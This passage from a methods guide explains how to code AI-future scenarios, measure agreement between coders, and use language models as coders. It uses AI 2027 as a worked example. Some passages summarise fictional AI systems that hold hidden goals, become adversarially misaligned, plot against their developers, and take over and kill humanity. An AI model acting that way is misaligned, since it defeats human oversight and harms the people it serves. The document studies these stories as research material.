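The last two schemes in the table code single harms, but a scenario usually contains several. *Take-Off* includes a race between developers, concentrated power, widespread job losses and AI systems with hidden goals, each of which belongs to a different subdomain of the MIT taxonomy. If the coder may enter only the best fit, as the MIT team did for single risks, the coding omits most of the story. Coding every subdomain as yes or no keeps all the hazards but produces 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible combinations, more than Kilian's grid. Nearly all of them would be empty in any corpus.

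The more serious problem is that there is no code for success. *Handover* would be coded for its effects on employment, but its treaty and its well-behaved AI systems would not be recorded. A story in which everything goes well would get no codes, and neither would a story written without considering the risks. Both would be blank in the table, so a researcher could not use it to find out which good futures are missing.

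Hazard codes also don't show whether a danger led to a disaster. If inspectors discover and destroy an AI-designed virus in one story, and the virus kills millions in another, both stories receive the same hazard code. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, and a scenario consists largely of such interactions. For instance, a race leads a company to skip its tests, and the untested system then fails.

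Coders could still use a risk taxonomy as a checklist alongside the main variables, ticking every category that applies and recording separately whether people prevented the harm. The taxonomy's rarely used categories can also suggest variables that the main scheme lacks. For example, the five variables used for *Sprint* and *Handover* do not record whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection, so a future in which humanity strikes a fair bargain with its AI successors could have the same profile as one in which it puts them to work.

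## Writing definitions that coders can apply

Two coders can call a takeoff "fast" when one means a few weeks and the other means a sudden jump. A codebook entry prevents this if it gives coders a question they can answer from the text, values that cover every possible answer, and the point in the story to which the question applies. It also needs to show how to code at least one difficult case.

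*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for writing definitions. It sorts the AI systems that governments use into five types and gives each a boundary rule. For instance, a system counts as hand-coded as long as people wrote its decision rules, and moves to the next type once it learns rules from data. Two systems need separate types only if they differ in their consequences for public values such as accountability. A similar test for AI scenarios is whether a distinction could change a decision that somebody would base on the map.

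### A definition that contradicts itself

An entry also has to mean the same thing wherever it appears. In its table, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) defines a "narrow" US lead over China as less than one year, but it describes the US as ahead "for at least 1 year" when explaining a combination it deleted. In *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese developer is two months behind in September 2027, so a coder would enter "yes" for a narrow lead under the first definition and "no" under the second.

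The deleted combination has a clear front-runner (at least a year ahead of every competitor), a narrow US lead and no multilateral agreement. Under the table's definition, an American front-runner cannot have a narrow lead over China, so the deletion makes sense, although the combination is just as impossible with an agreement. Under the other definition, an American front-runner always has a "narrow" lead, so the deletion would remove every future in which a US company is a year ahead and no agreement exists. The deletion fixes three of the nine yes-or-no parameters, so it removes 2⁶ = 64 of the 512 combinations.

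A second code seems to be reversed. CFG chose to exclude futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, but its code for them sets "guardrails against misuse" to 0, which means the safeguards are insufficient. Applied literally, the code excludes the misuse futures that CFG wanted to keep.

These errors may do little harm while the people who made them are writing the stories, because they know what they meant, but outside coders have only the codebook. A team can catch most of them by defining each value in one place, labeling values with words instead of 0 and 1, and asking someone who did not write the codebook to code a short invented story for each value.

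### A codebook for the five variables

| Variable | Question | Values | When to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When does AI first match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks? | before 2035; 2035 or later; never | at the milestone |
| Takeoff speed | How long does AI take to get from matching the best human AI researchers to far exceeding people at everything? | fast (under two years); slow (two years or more) | between the two milestones |
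| Polarity | Could any rival stop the strongest AI system, company or state from getting its way? | unipolar (no); multipolar (yes) | at the end of the story |
| Alignment outcome | Does the most capable AI system pursue goals that the people directing it would endorse? | aligned; misaligned | at the end of the story |
| Governance | Could anyone outside the developers lawfully block the leading project's next step? | strong (yes); weak (no) | during the takeoff |

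### Timeline

Many scenarios date a different milestone from the one in the table. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a survey in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. With a gap of 69 years between the two, coders cannot convert one milestone's date into another's by adding a fixed number of years.

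Coders can often avoid converting, because the milestones usually come in a known order. If a story has full automation of labour in 2033, AI must have matched top experts by then, so the value is "before 2035". If the first superhuman coder appears in 2036, the value is "2035 or later". Full automation in 2040 doesn't determine the value, because AI could have matched top experts long before.

A scenario that predicts a superhuman coder in 2034 is difficult to convert to an AGI date. In April 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, added one year to get from a superhuman coder to AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. That would put AGI in 2035. But in *AI 2027*, getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes only nine months, so AGI could still arrive in 2034. The codebook has to fix one conversion,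 and the coder should mark every date that depends on it.

Coders can't apply a vague milestone consistently until it is translated into abilities that someone could check. For example, when Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translated the phrase into abilities such as automating AI research fully or almost fully. The post invited corrections because the translation came from outside Anthropic. A coder who relies on such a translation should record who made it.

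A company's announcement doesn't count as the milestone. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI and releases a model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. That is a lower standard than matching top experts, so the coder keeps reading to find the milestone.

### Takeoff speed

Writers measure takeoff speed by calendar time, by how much AI speeds up AI research, or by economic growth. *AI 2027* is fast on the first two measures and slow on the third. AI matches the best human researchers in August 2027 and reaches superintelligence in December. OpenBrain's algorithms improve at 10 times the ordinary rate in June and about 50 times in September. But at the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence arrives, the new robot economy would still need about a year to double on its own. Economic growth becomes roughly thirty times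 faster "over the course of a few years", which counts as slow under a two-year threshold.

Other combinations are possible, because a research speed-up shows only how quickly work gets done, not how much progress is possible. The opening of the story, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an example. If ordinary research would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI working a hundred times faster would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. Progress would then stop, possibly well short of superintelligence.

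The codebook uses calendar time because stories most often supply dates. It sets the threshold at two years to avoid values where scenarios cluster. For example, if the clock started at the superhuman coder in March 2027, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would fall close to a one-year threshold, since its AI is only moderately beyond top experts eleven months later. A small difference in how coders read the story would then change the code.

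Scenarios in which people deliberately slow AI development are a borderline case for coding takeoff speed. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a verified international slowdown. Its co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In such a future, a fast takeoff is technically possible, but people prevent it. The coder enters "slow" for takeoff speed, because that variable records what happens, and notes the restraint under governance.

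### Polarity

The answer can differ for AI systems, companies and states. In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has absorbed its main American rivals, the US and China are still competing, and their AI systems are about equally capable. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant by the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind. That changes the number of leading companies but not the number of leading states. The question in the table is therefore about the strongest actor of any kind.

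The definition of polarity also has to specify a date. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese AI bargain with each other in 2028, and a joint successor replaces both in 2029, so the scenario changes from multipolar to unipolar. Polarity concerns who ends up dominant, so the coder uses the later date. A team that studies crises between rivals could add a second column for polarity at the moment superintelligence arrives.

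The slowdown ending is harder to code. A misaligned Chinese superintelligence survives, and the US gives it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. If the US has to bargain for that cooperation, the Chinese system may be able to do serious damage. But it is less capable than the American system and has less computing power, so "unipolar" fits better. The coder should mark this code as doubtful.

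### Alignment outcome

The result for people belongs in a separate column from alignment, with values such as "better off", "worse off" and "extinct", because living conditions don't reliably show what a system's goals are. In the race ending, most diseases have cures and poverty has ended in 2029, but the AI in charge cares nothing for people and wipes them out the following year. A coder who judged alignment by living conditions would have entered "aligned" for 2029. A system that faithfully serves a small group could also leave everyone else worse off.

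The codebook also has to specify whose endorsement counts. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American superintelligence is loyal to a committee of executives and officials, who use it in ways that are "largely good for the world". But Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the rule of such a group "could still fairly be described as technofeudalism". Coders can't survey the public in a fictional scenario, so the definition in the table uses the endorsement of the people who direct the system. An AI that obeys a tyrant therefore counts as aligned, which is one more reason to record the result separately.

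If two equally capable systems have different kinds of goals, neither value fits. The coder then enters "none of these" and adds a note.

### Governance

A team can first record who decides (developers, a government, both together or an international body) and how binding the rules are (none, voluntary or enforceable). Coders then use the question in the table to reduce these to "weak" or "strong", based on the powers that exist rather than their success. If coders judged governance by results, they would call it weak in every disaster, and the cell for strong rules that fail would always be empty.

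The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* shows how small the difference between weak and strong governance can be. In the race ending, government employees sit on the committee alongside company leaders, and it votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that may be plotting against the company. A majority can overrule the officials, so governance is weak. In the slowdown ending, changes to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules need "sign-off from the full Oversight Committee", which seems to give each official a veto. The government also uses a wartime production law to shut down the five trailing American projects. Governance in this ending counts as strong, but only within the US, because Washington and Beijing fail to agree on any limits. Someone studying treaties would need a separate column for international rules.

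### Stories that change, branch or leave something out

The date in the last column of the codebook deals with most changes over time. OpenBrain's successive models in *AI 2027* go from "mostly aligned" to "misaligned but not adversarially so" to "adversarially misaligned", and a coder without a fixed date could defend any of the three. If a change matters to the study, the team adds a column with another date. It should not invent a value such as "changing", which would group very different stories together.

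When two branches of a scenario share an opening, the coder codes it once and copies the codes to the second branch, to avoid coding the same text differently by accident.

Missing information needs three separate codes:

- *Silent*: the coder can find no passage that settles the question. Many positive visions of the future are silent on takeoff speed, for example.
- *Open*: the author raises the question and deliberately allows more than one answer.
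- *Inapplicable*: the question makes no sense for this story. If AI never reaches human level, as in Takahashi's "upper-bound" outcome, there is no takeoff to time.

Coders can easily confuse a scenario that allows for several values of a variable, one that is silent on it, and one to which it does not apply. The 2021 comparison of takeover stories gave Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff* the entry "outer or inner", which does not show whether the story allowed for both or never discussed the matter. Coders may also wrongly mark a variable inapplicable because a story stops early. If a scenario ends in 2030 with AI still below human level, AI might reach that level in 2033, in 2050 or never, so the scenario is silent on the timeline and takeoff speed may still apply.

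A simple safeguard is to require a quotation for every code. If there is no passage to quote, the coder enters "silent". If the passage only implies the value, the coder marks it as inferred. The coder never fills a blank by assuming present-day conditions, which is what Lauer's team did for environmental scenarios.

Coding a variable as "silent" or "open" complicates the count. A scenario that is silent on two variables with two values each could belong in any of four cells, so coders cannot assign it to one. It still provides information about pairs of variables, but only 3 of the 10. An open scenario is written to fit several cells. Counting it in all of them raises coverage, and a scenario that is open on three two-valued variables would fill eight cells by itself.

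The "inapplicable" code adds eight cells to the grid, raising the total from 32 to 40. Stories in which AI never reaches the milestone have no takeoff speed, but they can still differ on polarity, alignment and governance, which have two values each. If the team had recorded all three codes as blanks, it would have had to reread everything to separate these cases later.

### Coding both endings of *AI 2027*

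The table applies the codebook to the two endings and gives the words on which each code rests.

| Variable | Race ending | Passage | Slowdown ending | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | before 2035 | "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" (December 2027) | before 2035 | "better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task" (February 2028) |
| Takeoff speed | fast | best researchers matched "Aug 2027", superintelligence "Dec 2027" | fast | next systems "unfathomably superhuman" later in 2028 |
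| Polarity | unipolar | final AI "has no rival" | unipolar, doubtful | committee has "power over the fate of humanity" |
| Alignment outcome | misaligned | "inherits the distorted values of both parents" | aligned | "transparent, aligned" |
| Governance | weak | "votes 6–4 to continue internal use" | strong, doubtful | "sign-off from the full Oversight Committee" |
| Result for people | extinct | the few survivors are "mopped up by drones" | better off | "largely good for the world" |

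The race ending has the same profile as *Sprint*, the invented story of a company that loses control of its AI. The slowdown ending differs on alignment and governance. The two endings match on timeline only because the cut-off is far away. A boundary at the start of 2028 would separate them.

The takeoff code for the slowdown ending is partly inferred. The February 2028 passage describes what the next systems will be able to do if nobody pauses or slows development, and the President then decides to race China.

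### The text or the authors' beliefs

*AI 2027* never represented a single forecast of 2027 shared by all its writers. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was their modal year at publication, meaning the single most likely one, and their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecaster's median is the date by which they put the chance at 50%, and it can fall well after the mode if they think long delays are possible. Alexander gave a further reason for keeping 2027 in the story after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, saying "it would be annoying to change".

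The AI Futures Project reports that between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. By April 2026, the medians were moving earlier again. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

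The latest revision, from 10 November 2026, returns to the story's year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

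If coders used authors' beliefs, they would have to choose between authors and revise the code as those beliefs changed. If they used Lifland's median, they would have moved *AI 2027* to "2035 or later" in November 2025, when that median reached 2035, and back by November 2026, even though no event in the story had changed. If they used Kokotajlo's, they would have kept it at "before 2035" throughout.

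Beliefs would be even less help with the other variables. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page calls April 2027 the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and nearly everything that determines the other four codes happens later. The project also thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. The four months between the two takeoff milestones could then be anything from about three and a half weeks to 20 months, or nearly four years at the slow end if measured from the superhuman coder. The project wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, not as its best guess, so a coder looking for beliefs would have nothing to enter for that ending.

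The codebook should require coders to use the text, because a map of scenarios is meant to show which futures people have described. The story does contain evidence of what the team expected, since Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it was their best guess at each step of what would most likely happen next. But its date alone would mislead a reader who wants to know how soon experts expect advanced AI, which is a question about forecasts.

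Later events don't change the code either. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the story's pace, and they later revised the estimate to about 75%. In November, the team calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress by an amount the story doesn't reach until five months later.

The authors' forecasts can go in a separate column, with the forecaster, the date, the milestone and whether the figure is a mode or a median. The column also needs any conditions on the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced that their forecasts would now assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed no such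 slowdown. A median from January 2026 and one from August may therefore rest on different assumptions, even if the forecaster and the milestone are the same.

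## Measuring agreement between coders

A codebook works only if different people using it reach the same codes. To test this, a team can have two or more coders code the same scenarios independently, then compare their entries for each variable. The share of scenarios on which they agree is the obvious measure, but it can be high even if the coders can hardly tell a variable's values apart.

### Why raw agreement misleads

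Suppose two coders read 50 scenarios and decide whether the AI in each one is aligned or misaligned.

| | Second coder: misaligned | Second coder: aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: misaligned | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| First coder: aligned | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 46 | 4 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 46 of the 50 scenarios, or 92%. But a coder who entered "misaligned" for every scenario without reading any would also have agreed with the first coder on 46.

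Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that raw agreement depends partly on the number of values. Two coders who guess at random agree half the time if there are two values, but only a third of the time if there are three. Raw agreement also depends on how common each value is. If both coders at random give one value to 95% of the items and another to the remaining 5%, they agree on 90.5%.

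### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement. Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each value. In the example, both coders enter "misaligned" for 92% of the scenarios and "aligned" for 8%, so:

Aₑ = 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.853

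κ = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. The coder who always entered "misaligned" would score 0.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 4 out of 50, or 0.08. To find the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ), the analyst pools all 100 codes from both coders, 92 "misaligned" and 8 "aligned". The probability that two codes drawn from this pool differ is 2 × 92 × 8 / (100 × 99) = 0.149. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.149 = 0.46, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

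### Why rare values are the weak point

The coders agreed on 92% of entries overall, but agreement differed greatly between the two values. The second coder agreed with 44 of the first coder's 46 "misaligned" entries (96%) but only 2 of the 4 "aligned" entries (50%). Artstein and Poesio show that when one value is very common, kappa is close to the agreement on the rare one.

Rare codes are less reliable even if coders find them no harder to assign. Suppose 46 scenarios are misaligned and 4 are aligned, and a coder is right 95% of the time about both kinds. On average, the coder will correctly label 3.8 scenarios "aligned" but will also give that label to 2.3 misaligned ones. About 38% of the "aligned" codes will be wrong, compared with less than 1% of the "misaligned" codes. A cell defined by a rare value may hold only one scenario, so a single wrong code can hide a gap or create a false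 one.

Some researchers object that kappa is too harsh on lopsided data, since most of the codes may be correct. An alternative coefficient, S, assumes that chance alone would produce every value equally often. For the two coders in the example, S is 0.84, which most researchers would accept. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject S because unused and rarely used values inflate it. The codes in the example are good enough for someone who only wants to know whether most scenarios are misaligned. But someone looking for gaps needs to know which scenarios are the exceptions, and the coders agreed on only two of the six scenarios that at least one of them coded as "aligned".

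Small samples make the problem worse. If the second coder had changed one of the disputed codes to "aligned" to match the first, kappa would have risen from 0.46 to 0.63. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff advises that each value occur often enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. A value that coders use 8% of the time would require about 780 scenarios (5 / 0.08²), probably more than most teams will collect. A team with a smaller corpus can have two people code all of it and report the agreement on each value separately.

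### Choosing a coefficient

| Situation | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two coders, unordered values | kappa or alpha |
| Three or more coders, unordered values | Fleiss's kappa or alpha |
| Some coders did not code every scenario | alpha |
| Two coders, ordered values | weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| Three or more coders, ordered values | ordinal alpha |

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha for all of these situations. They object that kappa's estimate of chance agreement is based on each coder's own habits, so kappa can be higher when coders differ systematically. If all four disagreements in the example went the same way, with the first coder entering "aligned" six times and the second twice, kappa would rise from 0.457 to 0.468, while alpha would stay at 0.462. The objection is correct, but the effect is tiny here, and Artstein and Poesio find that the difference is usually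 small in practice. They also prefer alpha or a close relative for judging whether other coders could reproduce the results.

For ordered values, alpha can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate this with five people who rated 40 newspaper articles on how competitive each made a political candidate look, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3). Most disagreements were only one step apart, so alpha was higher with the order taken into account (0.76) than without it (0.48). The ordered version would suit the 1-to-5 scores in the UK government's scenarios, but not types of actor, such as companies and states.

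Treating a variable as ordered can change whether a study passes an agreement threshold. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), four people judge 12 items and leave 7 of the 48 entries blank. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as unordered and 0.82 if they are treated as ordered. A team should therefore decide before coding whether each variable has an order.

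Alpha can handle missing codes, but "silent" is itself a code. If the software treats "silent" as missing, it will ignore every case in which one coder found an answer and the other found none. For ordered variables, a team can report one figure for agreement on whether the text gives an answer and another for agreement on the answer where both coders found one.

### How much agreement is enough

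By Krippendorff's customary thresholds, an alpha of 0.8 or more supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative ones. Researchers disagree about these conventions. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff first proposed the 0.67 limit very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". According to a textbook they cite, 0.9 is acceptable to everyone. The 0.46 in the example is too low to use by Krippendorff's standard, but it counts as "moderate" on a more generous scale that many medical researchers use.

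The threshold should depend on how serious a mistake would be. An alpha of 0.7 might be enough for a rough count of fast takeoffs, but not for the claim that no scenario combines a fast takeoff with strong governance. A range is also more informative than a single number. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated that the true alpha lay between 0.71 and 0.81, with a 95% chance that it was below 0.8 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.7.

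### Agreement on whole profiles

Coefficients usually describe one variable at a time, but a scenario's cell depends on all of them together. If a coder is right 90% of the time on each variable and the errors are independent, a whole profile is correct with the following probability:

- five variables: 0.9⁵ = 59%
- nine variables: 0.9⁹ = 39%

Errors are probably not independent, because a vague text is hard to code on every variable. With 90% accuracy on each of five variables, 90% of the profiles would be correct if all the errors fell in the same scenarios, but only 50% would be if no scenario had more than one error. The team can't tell from the figures for single variables where in this range its study lies, so it should also report how often two coders produced identical profiles.

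Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, had raters judge whether reported AI incidents involved a particular group or system and whether they involved a particular kind of harm. An incident counted as a full match only if it met both conditions. They measured agreement on the two judgements combined, and the table gives the average kappa between pairs of human raters.

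| Topic | Raters | Who or what was involved | Kind of harm | Full match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries involving self-driving vehicles | 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| AI chatbots | 4 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

For vehicles, agreement on both conditions combined was lower than on either one alone. For chatbots, it was between the levels for the two conditions, perhaps because a disagreement about one condition doesn't matter if both raters reject the incident based on the other. In coding scenario profiles, every disagreement matters because a difference on any variable puts the scenario in another cell. The averages are rough because there were so few raters.

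### Evidence from comparable work

Narratives about AI futures have no established figure for agreement between coders. Lauer's environmental scenarios had a single coder, and neither the 2021 comparison of takeover stories nor Rice's table of takeoff views gives a coefficient. Barnett and colleagues report a kappa only for choosing abstracts. Research on AI in news and fiction has no standard figure either, and agreement on an article's tone would be weak evidence of agreement on polarity.

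The closest evidence comes from work on AI incidents and evaluations. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could have. Two team members coded the incidents independently and settled disagreements by consensus. Before those discussions, the team measured agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents. Agreement was highest on the type of harm, lower on the main cause, and lowest on whether a report without confirmed harm still suggested a plausible worst case. The coders had particular trouble separating improper from malicious use, a distinction that often depends on intent.

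Concrete categories are easier to code consistently. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted service outages by four causes, including infrastructure failures and operational failures. They tested their rules on about a fifth of the incidents and then revised the rules. Kappa for a later sample was 0.89.

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored evaluations of AI models on an ordered scale. Among items scored by two coders, 85% of score pairs matched exactly and 96% were within one point.

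Two smaller tests show that high agreement can be weak evidence of reliability. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents into types of measurement failure and agreed on every one. Coders who disagree on 14% of incidents in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the authors applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents to only five cases. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

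| Study | What coders judged | Double-coded sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Blindness* | type of measurement failure | 20 incidents | perfect |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | cause of an outage | 31 incidents | κ = 0.89 |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | evaluations of social impact | 140 and 250 items | α = 0.75 and 0.83 |
| Jiao and colleagues | type of harm | 150 incidents | α = 0.73 |
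| Jiao and colleagues | main cause | 150 incidents | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | plausible worst case | 150 incidents | κ = 0.58 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | features of a security incident | 5 incidents | 0.65 to 0.78 |

The figures suggest that coders of AI scenarios will agree more on a stated date than on whether a rival could have stopped the leading company. They are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different coefficients and samples.

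Evidence on the coding of AI risks is thinner, since the MIT AI Risk Repository had only one coder per risk.

Rystrøm and colleagues judged that it would take too much work to double-code enough of the 91 papers they coded on AI in government for a useful estimate of agreement. Instead, a second author reviewed the 148 passages that the first coder had flagged as imprecise and overturned 20 of the flags (14%). The second author could not add flags, so the check couldn't reveal passages the first coder had missed. Similarly, a scenario team that rechecked only its unusual codes would remove some wrongly coded exceptions but miss any real exceptions that had been given ordinary codes.

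### Dated predictions

A well-known dataset shows that a prediction with a date is not necessarily easier to code than a story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, commissioned two people to gather public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala then categorised the predictions, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

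In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong describes making judgement calls about phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. For a prediction made in 2010, the end date would be 2040 and the midpoint of the range 2025, so the two readings would get different codes if the cut-off were 2035. No agreement coefficient seems to exist for these calls.

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* used 95 timeline predictions and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later traced this result to a mistake in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet. The main clue, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, was that the public dataset did not divide people into experts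 and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

The two groups that Armstrong and Sotala compared were mixtures. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, one combined experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who listened to experts. AI Impacts did not have time to classify everyone properly and repeat the analysis, so it compared AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others in an edited version of the dataset. It thought their predictions looked fairly different.

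Perfect agreement would not have prevented this mistake, because coders can agree on every code and still combine the codes wrongly. Publishing the full table of codes lets outsiders catch such errors.

### A procedure for testing a codebook

The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* describes a cycle in which a second coder codes the data, the team examines the disagreements and revises the scheme, and the process repeats until agreement is high enough. For AI scenarios, the cycle could have six steps:

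1. **Choose a training set.** Pick 10 to 20 scenarios that include rare values, silent variables and at least one branching story.
2. **Code independently.** Each coder works alone from the written codebook and copies out the passage behind each code.
3. **Discuss the disagreements.** Work out whether each one came from a slip, a missed passage, an unclear rule or a text that supports both readings.
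4. **Revise the codebook.** Write down every decision as a rule, then stop changing the rules.
5. **Code a fresh test set.** Draw new scenarios at random and calculate agreement before anyone discusses them. If it is too low, revise the codebook again and draw another set.
6. **Code the corpus and adjudicate.** A third person settles the remaining disagreements. The team keeps both original codes, the final code and the reason for it.

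The test set has to contain new scenarios because the coders have already agreed on answers for the training set. A high score on that set could show only that they remember the discussion. The team should also calculate agreement before adjudication, because afterward it will be 100% by design.

Some texts will remain ambiguous under any rule. The record should mark their final codes as disputed so that readers can check whether a reported gap depends on them.

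### Agreement is not accuracy

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means that a coder assigns the same codes when rereading the text, which even a single coder can test. Replicability means that different coders working independently assign the same codes. Accuracy means that the codes match a trusted standard. Kappa and alpha normally measure replicability, because a trusted standard rarely exists.

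Coders who share the same assumptions can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a story ends with one AI system in charge of the world and never describes its goals. Two coders who have read many takeover stories may both enter "misaligned", although the correct code is "silent". If they do this throughout the corpus, kappa will be high, and it will look as if no story leaves the AI's goals open.

Krippendorff warns that agreement is inflated when coders know each other well, have a stake in the result, settle uncertainties together, or receive undocumented training. This is a problem for coding AI scenarios, because the people who know the terms best often belong to the same small community. But coders with no background may disagree because they don't understand the text, as the security taxonomy's trial suggests. One solution is to train coders from outside the field and record exactly what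 they learned.

A team can also pair coders with different expectations about AI. Artstein and Poesio compare this to consulting an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who will agree less often than like-minded analysts but deserve more trust when they do agree. If a coder who expects AI to go well and one who expects disaster both call a scenario "aligned", shared prejudice is an unlikely explanation.

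Short invented stories whose correct codes are known provide a limited test of coders' accuracy. A few should go against what coders expect, such as a fast takeoff that ends well or a single ruling AI whose goals the text never reveals. Asking writers to check how their published scenarios were coded can also help, as it did when Joe Carlsmith corrected the 2021 comparison. But the writer has to point to a passage that supports the correction.

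## Using language models as coders

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that processes and produces text. It can code a scenario in seconds or minutes when given a prompt that contains the scenario, the codebook and instructions for the answer. To be useful, it has to follow a narrative that may be as long as a book, apply definitions that differ from everyday usage, quote the passage that supports each code, and enter "silent" if there is no such passage. Most published tests use much shorter texts and check only whether models apply definitions as people do.

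Speed is also less of an advantage here than in most text research. Lauer coded 342 environmental scenarios alone, and coding 200 AI scenarios on five variables takes only 1,000 decisions. A model is more useful as an extra coder, because people can recheck the scenarios where its codes differ from theirs. It is also useful for recoding the whole corpus whenever the codebook changes.

### How well models code text

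In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled texts better than crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Haman (2026) reviews that early work in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* and tests 59 newer models on 1,000 social media posts about academic research. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels on 97–99% of the posts. But AI models wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those that three advanced models labelled identically, so the result applies to clear cases.

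*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides a better comparison of models with people. The researchers took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three authors coded the same texts from the same codebooks.

On the seven questions where the three human coders agreed most, their average alpha (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven questions, the human coders' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models had an alpha between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. These figures are low by the usual standards, partly because the human coders had no training and did not discuss difficult cases. The study shows that models can match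 careful but untrained readers, though not that either would be reliable enough to support a claim about a gap.

A better codebook helped both people and models. For a question about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with them, although two small older models did worse than before. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) calls the codebook the main way to control quality, and cites evidence that giving a model the full definitions instead of only a category's name changes how valid its codes are. A scenario team should therefore put the whole codebook in the prompt, including the difficult cases.

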